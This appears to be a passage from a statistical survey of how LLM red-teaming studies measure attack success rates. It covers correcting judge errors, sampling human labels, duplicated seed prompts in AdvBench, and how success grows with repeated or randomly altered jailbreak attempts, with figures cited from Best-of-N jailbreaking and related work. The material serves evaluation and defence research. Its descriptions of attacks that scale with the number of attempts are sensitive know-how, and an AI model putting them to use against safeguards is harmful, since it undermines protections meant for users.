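If a judge has the same recall and specificity on two targets, the expected difference between their reported rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's index. A judge that does better than chance will therefore shrink the gap but keep the order. If the judge's error rates differ between the targets, the order may not be preserved, as in the version of Chouldechova and colleagues' example in which the second target is safer. The table adds the corrected rates.

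| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Judge's recall | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 54% |
| Corrected with each target's own error rates | 50% | 40% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 38% | 52% |

Correcting both targets with the average error rates makes the estimated gap between them wrong by 13 points instead of 8, because the formula divides the original error by 0.6. A researcher who validates the judge once and applies the same correction to every target could get a less accurate result than by making no correction.

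Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data when comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Separate error rates removed the bias towards Qwen but gave an interval from −64 to +53, which is too wide to be useful. The judge's index was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

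Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model, and the difference between them, as a warning sign. This would not have revealed the reversed order in the table, where the index is 0.6 for both targets. Fiedler does say that a small difference is necessary but not sufficient. On maths questions, the shared correction found a clear gap between two nearly equal models even though the difference in the index could have been zero. Recall and specificity for each target are more informative, and Fiedler's checklist includes both.

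### Which responses people should label

To count both false alarms and missed successes, researchers can draw one random sample from the flagged responses and another from the rest, and weight the results by the size of each group. If the judge flags $N_1$ of $N$ responses and leaves $N_0$ unflagged, and people find a share $a$ of the flagged sample and a share $b$ of the unflagged sample to be unsafe, then

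$$\hat p=\frac{N_1}{N}\,a+\frac{N_0}{N}\,b.$$

The example has 2,007 flagged and 7,993 unflagged responses. Suppose people label 200 of each and find 49 unsafe responses among the flagged ones and none among the others. The estimated success rate is $0.2007\times0.245$, or 4.9%. At the price Souly and colleagues paid for five labels per response, labeling these 400 responses would cost about $740.

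If a sample of 200 unflagged responses contains no unsafe ones, up to 1.5% of all unflagged responses could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. That would mean 120 successful attacks that the judge missed, which would add 1.2 percentage points to a success rate of about 5%. Reducing this uncertainty to 0.1 points would require labeling about 2,400 unflagged responses, nearly all of them safe.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity need to be calculated with the weights because the sample over-represents flagged responses, which include every false alarm. In the sample of 400, the judge correctly left 200 of the 351 safe responses unflagged, so its unweighted specificity is 57% instead of 84%. With the unweighted figures, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would give a success rate of −40%.

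Published audits often use balanced samples of this kind. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, sampled equal shares of apparent successes and failures and checked them by hand. People agreed with 98% of the final judge's verdicts, and every error was a false success. Since half the sample was reported successes, this implies that people rejected about 4% of them. The paper rightly cautions that finding no missed successes in the sample does not prove that the judge missed none outside it.

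*AI Security Leaderboard* balanced part of its sample in the same way and spread it across models and kinds of harm. The extra labels by subject were useful because its evaluators missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. Using a single recall figure for both would make the corrected rate too low for biology and too high for cyber.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

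Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's rate on a large set of responses and subtracts the judge's average excess over people on a small random sample. If $\hat z_j$ is the judge's label for sampled response $j$, $z_j$ the human label and $m$ the size of the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}}=q-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat z_j-z_j).$$

Suppose people label 400 random responses from the run and find 20 unsafe, while the judge flags 80 of the same 400. The judge's rate is then 15 percentage points too high on this sample. Subtracting 15 points from the judge's rate over the whole run, 20.1%, gives an estimated true rate of 5.1%. This method doesn't need separate estimates of recall and specificity, and it is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided that the labelled responses are a random sample of the run.

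A bad judge still adds noise, so a refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give it:

$$\hat p_\lambda=\bar z+\lambda\,(q-\bar{\hat z}).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the share of the sample that people call unsafe and $\bar{\hat z}$ the share that the judge flags. With $\lambda=0$ the judge has no influence, and $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best $\lambda$, which is about 0.23 in the example. It also proves that with large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, and that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

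The variance formulas show how much the choice matters for the example, with 400 human labels in every case.

| Method | 95% margin around a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | ±4.4 points |
| PPI, random sample | ±3.6 points |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±2.1 points |
| PPI++, random sample | ±1.9 points |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged, weighted | ±1.3 points |

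Using only the human labels gives a better estimate than Rogan-Gladen or ordinary PPI. Even with PPI++, the 9,600 responses that only the judge labelled improve the estimate only about as much as 90 more human labels would. The judge is most useful for choosing which responses people should label, since most of the unsafe responses are among those it flags. The margins of error are approximate, especially for the weighted sample, where very few unflagged responses are unsafe. They are also calculated as if responses were independent, so they are too narrow when many attempts share a few seed prompts.

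Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, however many responses the judge labels. When both are 90%, the method has an advantage only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. They then tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

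The corrected intervals usually contained the true win rate. With 10% of the Chatbot Arena votes as human labels, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained it in 95% to 99% of random splits for six models. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on three pairs of newer models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In some of these comparisons, intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. At the 90% level, PPI++ intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide and usually contained the true rate, while Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. The 41 to 49 human labels in each test would alone give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision.

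Shen and colleagues studied a case closer to red-teaming, estimating how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. Their method fits the success rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, roughly the gain from labelling 10% more responses. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Restricting the error rates can introduce a bias that more data will not remove, so the restriction is most useful with small samples.

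### Reusing labels from another data set

Unlike PPI, Rogan-Gladen can use labels from a data set with a different share of unsafe responses. In Gao's validation set, the HarmBench classifier flagged 7.6 percentage points more responses than people did. Subtracting this difference from the example's reported 20.1%, as PPI does, gives 12.5%, whereas Rogan-Gladen with error rates from the same set gives 5%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased when the true rate differed between the labelled and test data, but PPI did not.

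The simulations assume that recall and specificity are the same in both data sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes the same assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar, measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, and applied them to 65,704 pairs. With a recall of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, the correction raises a raw rate of 50% to 56% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.2%. The paper lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. To allow for related pairs, it resampled whole papers when calculating its intervals. In red-teaming, this would mean resampling seeds.

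It is much harder to defend the assumption of constant error rates in red-teaming, where a new attack or target can change the kind of response the judge sees. Even if the error rates were constant, the size of the validation set would limit the precision of the result. With Gao's 596 labels and the example's 10,000 attempts, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval for the true success rate from 0% to about 9%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 326 safe responses, so running more attempts would barely narrow the interval. Labelling 400 responses from the run itself, half of them flagged by the judge and half not, would give a narrower interval without assuming that the judge's error rates are the same as on another data set.

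## How seed prompts change the result

Correcting for a judge's errors gives a better estimate of how often attacks succeeded on a study's seed prompts, but the same attacker, target and judge could produce a very different success rate with other seeds. The seeds are a sample of the harmful goals the study is about, and that sample can be too small or unrepresentative.

### Harm categories and their weights

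An overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of harm:

$$\text{ASR}=\sum_c w_c\,a_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the share of attempts in category $c$ and $a_c$ is the success rate there. Suppose a target gives in to 10% of requests for information about malware and 60% of requests for working malicious code. If 80% of the seeds ask for information, the overall rate is 20%. If 80% ask for code, it is 50%, although the target is the same.

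Real test sets differ in their mix of requests. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public sets of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and combine requests for harmful information with requests for code in different proportions, so Young and Moody declined to pool their refusal rates. They cite their own unpublished tests, in which 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap was between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The sets also have few prompts about attacks on firmware, hardware, connected devices and software supply chains. Reweighting can correct for a category with too few seeds only if the category has at least some.

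No way of weighting the categories is neutral. The weights could reflect how often real users make each kind of request or how much damage a successful attack would do, or they could all be equal. Publishing the success rate for each category lets readers apply their own weights.

### Vague requests and harmless ones

If a seed prompt is vague, an attacker can succeed with something harmless. One goal in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) was to get a target to output raw ANSI escape sequences, which are control codes that a terminal executes instead of displaying. Some of these codes are dangerous, but others only format text, and according to the paper, some of its successes were of the less worrying kind. A narrower seed would specify the dangerous codes. However, each narrow seed covers fewer cases, and the target may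 fail simply because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Some seeds are hardly harmful even when they are specific. In the pool of requests that Zymet and colleagues used, for example, one group of successful requests, which they labelled "financial fraud", includes a question about a well-known businessman's Bitcoin investments. If 10% of the seeds are harmless, the target answers all of them and the judge counts every answer as a success, a 5% success rate on the harmful seeds becomes 14.5% overall. The boundary between harmful and harmless requests is also disputed. Chao and colleagues concede that AI companies might disagree about whether a model should refuse some of JailbreakBench's harmless examples.

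### AdvBench and the lists that borrow from it

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a test set of 520 requests written by a language model without safety training. The researchers wrote 50 requests by hand, showed the model five of them at random, asked for ten more, and repeated the process. The test set contains duplicates, probably because drawing the examples from such a small pool made the model repeat itself.

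Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition in AdvBench. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request in the list reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests, or about 234, were duplicated. Removing duplicates would delete fewer than that, since one request from each group would stay. If the duplicated requests all came in pairs, about 117 would be deleted.

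At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with 84% of HarmBench and nearly 94% of an AdvBench-sized sample of school maths problems. Some of the similarity at this threshold may come from stock phrasing in requests for different things, so the result at 0.95 is stronger evidence of duplication.

Practitioners have noticed the problem as well. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) quotes one who found that most entries in BeaverTails, another safety data set, described the same harmful actions in different words. A second practitioner made a similar complaint about AdvBench.

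*Graph of Attacks* (2025) tests on only 50 of AdvBench's 520 requests, partly because of the duplicates and partly to limit costs and match earlier studies. A result "on AdvBench" can therefore refer to either the full list or the short one. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises the short list for having almost one request per topic, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack failed because of the topic or the wording. For estimating an overall success rate, though, 50 requests on 50 topics are better than ten versions of each of five requests.

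Newer lists also borrow from older ones. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related set called TDC. Good results on all three lists therefore count some of the same requests more than once. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, reuse also carries over the original definitions of harm, which the practitioners in the study rarely questioned.

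Golchin and Wetter report that success rates rose sharply when they rewrote the requests in less openly sinister language. Some of that rise would be spurious if the new wording also made the requests less harmful.

### Requests the target may have seen

Public requests can end up in a target's training data. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who fine-tunes a model against a fixed list of requests may teach it to refuse those requests without making it safer in general. The attack success rate on that list would then understate how vulnerable the model is to other requests. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

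Researchers could test directly whether a target has learned a public list of seed requests by pairing each request with a new one that is equally harmful and on the same topic. A higher attack success rate on the new requests would suggest that it has. Keeping seeds private avoids this problem, but then outsiders cannot check them for duplicates or harmless requests.

### Goals, examples and attack styles

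A seed can state a goal, give a specific example of it or prescribe an attack style. For the bookshop chatbot that must not give away endings, the goal might be "reveal how a detective novel ends". An example would name the novel, and the attack style might be presenting the question as part of a pub quiz.

If the seed prompt gives only a goal, the attacker has to choose the example and the style, so the result reflects how well it chooses both. Adding an example specifies what the attacker has to achieve and makes success easier to check. If the seed also prescribes the style, the person or model that wrote it has made a choice the attacker would otherwise have to make. Two attackers with the same success rate may therefore differ in ability if one received fully written tactics and the other a single sentence.

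### Why 1,000 attempts can count as 64

Attackers often write many variants of each seed, which makes a study look larger than it is. If a target has learned to refuse everything on one topic, 50 variants on that topic will mostly fail together. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, whose answers tend to be alike. They divide the number of interviews by the design effect,

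$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts per seed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same seed. At $\rho=0$, results from the same seed are no more alike than results from different seeds. At $\rho=1$, every attempt at a seed has the same result.

Suppose an attacker writes 50 variants of each of 20 seeds, 40% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and $\rho$ is 0.3. With this correlation, an attempt has a 58% chance of success if another attempt at the same seed succeeded, and a 28% chance if the other failed. The design effect is

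$$1+49\times0.3=15.7,$$

so the 1,000 attempts give as much information about the overall rate as $1{,}000/15.7\approx64$ independent ones. The standard error rises from

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{1{,}000}}\approx1.5\text{ points}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{64}}\approx6.1\text{ points},$$

and the 95% interval widens from 37–43% to 28–52%.

Writing more variants would hardly help. The effective number of attempts can never exceed the number of seeds divided by $\rho$, which is 67 here. Spreading the same 1,000 attempts over more seeds works much better:

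| Seeds | Variants per seed | Design effect | Effective attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 15.7 | 64 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

The correction applies when the seeds represent a wider population of goals. A developer who cares only about those 20 goals can ignore it and use a standard error of about 1.3 points, because differences between seeds would no longer count as sampling error.

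Near-duplicate prompts inflate the seed count. Five wordings of one request are closer to one seed with five variants than to five separate seeds. AdvBench contains such near-duplicates, so its 520 requests amount to fewer than 520 distinct seeds.

### Reporting and resampling by seed

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate $\rho$ for their own study if they record successes and attempts for each seed. Publishing those counts also lets readers drop doubtful seeds, merge duplicates or change the weights.

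Resampling by seed gives an interval without estimating $\rho$. The researcher randomly draws as many seeds as the study had, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then calculates the success rate over all the attempts from each drawn seed, counting a seed's attempts again each time it is drawn. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. If the study fixed the number of seeds in each harm category, each sample should keep those numbers.

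In the earlier example, four seeds had five, one, zero and zero successes in five attempts each, an overall success rate of 30%. Resampling individual attempts gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while resampling seeds gives about 21. Even the larger figure is unreliable, because four seeds are too few to show how much success rates vary between seeds.

When two attackers use the same seeds, the researcher should calculate the difference in their success rates for each seed and resample those differences. Seeds that are hard for one attacker are often hard for the other, so taking the difference removes much of the variation between seeds. The estimated difference can then be more precise than either attacker's success rate.

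### Four methods of choosing seeds

Four recent red-teaming methods differ in how much they fix in advance. Three look for harmful responses. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes the fourth, which looks for mistakes on ordinary tasks.

| Method | What the attacker starts from | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues | A goal, a generated example and a generated disguise | The target did what the goal describes |
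| Hu and colleagues | One of 14 written safety policies | The response breaks the policy |
| Zymet and colleagues | A harmful request and one or more tactics from a large pool | A safety classifier calls the response unsafe |
| Khandelwal | One of 45 ordinary tasks | The response departs from the specified behaviour |

Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia generated seeds by giving a large language model a one-sentence goal and having it write specific examples and ways to disguise the request. They combined these into instructions for a smaller attacker model, which they trained with reinforcement learning. On the 15 goals in its training data, such as eliciting insults or profanity, training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.9% to 85%. On new goals, the rate rose from 20.9% to 29.4%, and an attacker trained against a different target reached 37.8%.

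The drop from 85% to 29.4% doesn't show how much harder the new goals were, because the judge changed as well. A language model scored the familiar goals, while garak, an open-source testing tool, scored the new ones with pattern matching and other programmed checks.

For some new goals, the success rate was 0% both before and after training because the generated seeds had altered the goal. In one case, the target was supposed to produce an image link that leaked personal data. The detector looked for an image link, but the instructions did not make clear that the link had to be for an image. Anyone who saw only the 0% could have concluded that the target was robust.

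The test on new goals used 29,400 prompts, but the paper lists only six goals for it (the image link is not among them). Three of them are to make the target import nonexistent software packages, each in a different programming language. If results for prompts with the same goal had a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, 29,400 prompts spread evenly over six goals would count as about 20 independent attempts. The researchers varied the target, the judge, the reward and the length of training, but never varied the seeds while keeping everything else fixed.

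Hu and colleagues give their attacker one of the 14 policies behind Llama Guard, each of which describes a kind of unsafe response, and the attacker generates its own requests. This leaves no fixed list of requests for a target to memorise, and covering a new harm takes only a new policy. But someone still has to decide what the policies include and how much each one counts. The average gives all 14 equal weight, so specialised financial, medical or legal advice counts as much as help with violent crime.

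An attacker without fine-tuning had an average success rate of 21.1% against Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt counted as a success only if all five sampled responses to it were unsafe. The paper's 99.5% success rate on HarmBench against GPT-4o isn't comparable, because it was measured per seed, with 30 prompts for each request, and by a different judge.

The paper's closest test of seeds alone changed half of the attacker's instructions and kept the attacker, target and judge the same. In the changed half, the attacker saw an earlier successful attack and had to write one on a different topic. The average success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%, and the number of distinct topics per policy rose from 196 to 225. If the unchanged half still succeeded 21.1% of the time, the changed half succeeded only about 11.5% of the time, which would mean that steering the attacker away from topics that had worked cut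 its success rate nearly in half.

The researchers also compared two sets of examples for fine-tuning the attacker. Both had 2,000 examples per policy, but they made one by removing near-duplicates from a larger pool. Removing near-duplicates lowered the success rate only slightly, from 56.2% to 52.5%, and nearly doubled the number of topics, from 182 to 346.

**Learned selection.** Zymet and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much the choice of seeds can change a success rate. They compared random and learned selection from the same pool of requests and tactics, using the same attacker, target and judge. One version of the learned selector favoured exploring the pool, and another favoured repeating what had worked. Each made 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B.

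| Selection | Success rate per attempt | Successes | Different requests among the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8% | 876 | 864 |
| Learned, exploring | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Learned, repeating | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 |

Repeating what had worked raised the success rate fivefold, but it raised the number of different requests with a successful attack by only 22%, because the selector kept choosing the same requests with new tactics. The exploring version found successful attacks for more requests, though its success rate was about a third as high. It was therefore better for a developer who wants to know which goals an attacker can achieve.

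A selector that learns from success will also favour requests that are barely harmful, like the question about Bitcoin, since targets are more likely to answer them. Selectors trained on Mistral-7B did better than random selection against Llama-3-70B without retraining, reaching up to 25.4%. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models share weaknesses. It could also mean that the selectors were choosing requests that most models will answer.

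Because the selector chooses requests and tactics together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. A separate test increased the number of tactics in each instruction from one to three. With random selection, the success rate hardly changed (25.2% to 25.0% against Mistral-7B, and 18.3% to 17.7% against Llama-3.3-70B). With learned selection, it fell from 55.8% to 37.1% against Llama-3.3-70B, while the number of different successful requests rose from 1,900 to 2,725. The researchers link the lower success rate to the larger input, which slows the selector's learning.

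Khandelwal wrote 45 seeds on reasoning, instruction-following and tool use, each with a reference answer and a description of correct behaviour. Khandelwal wrote these before any judge saw a response, which gives the judges a more definite standard than a general idea of harm. However, the standard can stop applying once the attacker rewrites the task. One rewriting method adds conflicting requirements, which may leave no correct response. One seed is difficult even before rewriting because it asks for both a summary of exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation.

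The target, Llama-3.1-8B, failed on all 45 seeds within five attempts. This result is weak evidence about the model, because Khandelwal deliberately chose a weak target and wrote 15 of the seeds to probe failures seen in a pilot run. Khandelwal also reports no failure rate for the original tasks, so it is unclear how much the attacks raised it.

The number of attempts is more informative. It averaged 2.4 for instruction-following and 1.1 for the other two categories. The paper reports these averages for all 45 seeds, but they seem to describe only the 30 pilot seeds, because the table of successful rewriting methods adds up to 30 and the reported 90% success on the first attempt is impossible with 15 seeds per category.

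### The missing comparison

Ablations that change only the set of seed prompts seem to be rare, and none of these four papers includes one. Such a test could start by removing duplicates and requests that are not clearly harmful from AdvBench and from a set of newly written requests. It could then run the same attacker, target and judge on both sets, with the same harm categories and the same number of attempts per seed. Repeating the test on a second target would show whether the choice of seeds can also change which of the two models looks safer.

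## How the success rate depends on turns and attempts

Two runs with the same seeds, attacker, target and judge can have very different success rates if one allows more attempts per seed. The extra attempts raise the rate more when the target is slightly vulnerable on every seed than when it is completely vulnerable on only a few.

### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt at seed $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, whatever happened on the other attempts. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$. The expected success rate per seed is the average of this over the $n$ seeds:

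$$\text{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

The three targets in the table all have a success rate of 10% with one attempt.

| Chance of success on each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every seed | 10% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 20% on half the seeds, 0% on the rest | 10% | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% on one seed in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

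For a given single-attempt success rate, the per-seed rate is highest when every seed has the same chance of success, because repeating a seed that has already succeeded doesn't raise the per-seed rate. The correlation $\rho$ between two attempts at the same seed is 0 for the first target and 1 for the last.

The number of attempts can also change which target looks safer. A target that fails every time on one seed in five, and never on the others, has a success rate of 20% however many attempts are allowed. It looks less safe than the first target in the table with one attempt (20% against 10%) but safer with three (20% against 27%). Published success rates therefore can't be compared unless their attempt budgets are also reported.

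Researchers who store every response can report the whole curve. If $c$ of the $M$ stored responses to a seed are successes, the chance that a random set of $k$ contains at least one is

$$1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}.$$

With two successes in 100 responses, this calculation gives a success rate of 19% for ten attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses it and warns that the result describes $k$ attempts only if the stored responses come from attempts that differ. If the attacker sends the same prompt each time and the target always gives the same answer, 100 attempts amount to one. The paper recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each seed by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

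### Asking the same question again

Repetition alone can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a comparison that reported success rates of 89% for varying a model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the prompt. The first attack had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while GCG had one. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

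To find out how much of the 89% came from repetition, they drew 49 responses to each of the study's 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models, at each of 49 sampling settings. They also added higher temperatures, which make word choice more random. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

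Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others. In a simplified example, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% with either one response or 49. If those 20 instead succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time, the rate is still 20% with one response but rises to 94% with 49.

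Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the same request. They sent 160 unaltered requests from another published evaluation to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original evaluation had a success rate of 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%.

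The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were also hardly harmful, and text sampled at such a high temperature is often incoherent, which makes it hard to judge. This part of the paper assumes a perfect judge to isolate the effect of repetition. Its recommendation that a new attack should have to beat repeated sampling of the original request is still sensible, because that baseline needs no attacker model.

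Labels such as "top-1" do not make clear how many attempts were allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "top-1" for success on any of several attempts at a seed, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak template across all seeds.

### Ten thousand attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) raised the number of attempts to 10,000 per request, each a copy with small random changes such as altered capitalization. On 159 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.6% with one unaltered attempt, 41% with 100 altered copies and 78% with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it was 50% with 100 copies, which cost $9, and 89% with 10,000. These models are now old, but work on attempt budgets still starts from how the success rate grew with the number of attempts.

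Repeating the requests and randomly altering them both raised the success rate. With 500 attempts, altered requests had a per-seed success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of unaltered ones, depending on which of three text models was the target. But when Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the target gave a harmful response only about 20% of the time.

They found that success rates roughly followed a power law,

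$$-\log(\text{ASR}_N)=aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each target. The two Claude figures for altered copies imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so the rate would rise from 41% at 100 attempts to about 62% at 1,000 and 78% at 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, but the curve never levels off below 100%. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, although they were consistently too low for the targets that ended with the highest rates.

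### Power law or exponential

A power law makes the last resistant seeds expensive to break. Under an exponential law, by contrast, each further attempt removes the same share of the remaining failures. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, explain when each should appear. If $P$ is the chance that a response to a randomly chosen seed is safe, the share of seeds that survive $k$ attempts is the average of $P^k$. Under a mild assumption about the safest seeds, this is approximately

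$$1-\text{ASR}_k\approx C\,e^{-\mu k}\,k^{-\nu}$$

for large $k$. The constant $\mu$ depends on the safest seeds. If some seeds are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and a power law remains. If even the safest seed has some minimum chance of an unsafe response, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues also derive both cases from a model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which a stronger attack acts like a stronger magnetic field.

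The paper tests the prediction with up to 128 responses per request on Llama and OLMo models and on one GPT model. Without an attack, the success rate grew slowly, as the power law predicts. When adversarial text was added to the requests, Llama-3.2-3B moved to the faster exponential growth, while the GPT model stayed close to a power law. The evidence for exponential growth is thin where it matters most, when few requests are left without a success. One such request is 0.2% of the AdvBench list, so the curves cannot be measured much below that level. The paper also reports attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other commercial models, but with only one response per request, so those results cannot show how success grows with more attempts.

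*Escaping Alignment*, published later in 2026, disputes both laws. It ran 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text. On a small Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, whereas a power law would keep it constant. The growth then became exponential, but the paper attributes this to the finite number of requests. Eventually nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest request, and the chance of still failing on any single request always falls exponentially with more attempts. The change came earlier when the analysis used fewer requests.

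Under both explanations, the exponential phase starts earlier when an attack raises the chance of success on the hardest seeds. They differ on whether that phase would still occur with an unlimited supply of seeds, which no test on a few hundred requests can settle.

The judge's errors alone may also produce the exponential phase. If the judge wrongly flags even a small share of safe responses on every seed, no seed can look perfectly safe, so $\mu$ is positive however well the target behaves. In *Escaping Alignment*, the more permissive judge flagged even the hardest request about once in 100 attempts, and the exponential phase began soon afterwards. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. In a blind check, humans confirmed only 14% of the permissive judge's flags on the small Qwen model, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's.

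The paper's own formula, fitted to at most 100 attempts, predicted the share of surviving requests at up to 10,000 attempts to within about 25% on two Qwen models. A fitted power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the labels. However, the formula predicts what a judge will flag, and it has been tested up to 10,000 attempts only on small open models.

### How false alarms accumulate

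Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe responses, and its errors are independent. A target that never gives an unsafe response will still appear to fail at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-f)^k$.

| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
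| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

A judge with 99% specificity would do better than almost any in the published validations. Yet with 100 attempts per seed, it would give a perfectly safe target a measured success rate of 63%. To keep that rate below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 safe responses. Confirming that accuracy would take roughly 6,000 safe responses with none wrongly flagged, but many validation sets have only a few hundred.

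Errors are rarely independent, though. If the same 1% average came from a tenth of the seeds, each with a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about 10% of seeds would have a false success after 100 attempts. Clustered errors therefore inflate the per-seed success rate less than independent errors would. To measure how much errors cluster, researchers need several human-labelled responses from the same seed, so a validation set with one response per seed is not enough.

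### Stopping at the first flagged response

Moving on to the next seed after the first reported success saves money but introduces another bias. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of a real success and a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the attacker may make 100 attempts per seed. The judge will flag a response on 87% of seeds. If people then check those responses and reject the false alarms, half remain, and the success rate falls to 43%. An attacker that continued past the false alarms would have had a real success on 63% of seeds, so the reported rate is too high without human review and too low with it.

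In this example, more attempts can never raise the reviewed success rate above 50%, because the search stops at the first flag, which is as likely to be false as real. The curve therefore levels off. Hughes and colleagues saw such plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They had reviewed every flagged response by hand and counted the false positives as failures, but the search on those requests had already ended. They point out that the plateaus wrongly suggest a firm limit, and that resuming the search would give a better estimate. They had also added extra stopping rules to make such premature endings less common.

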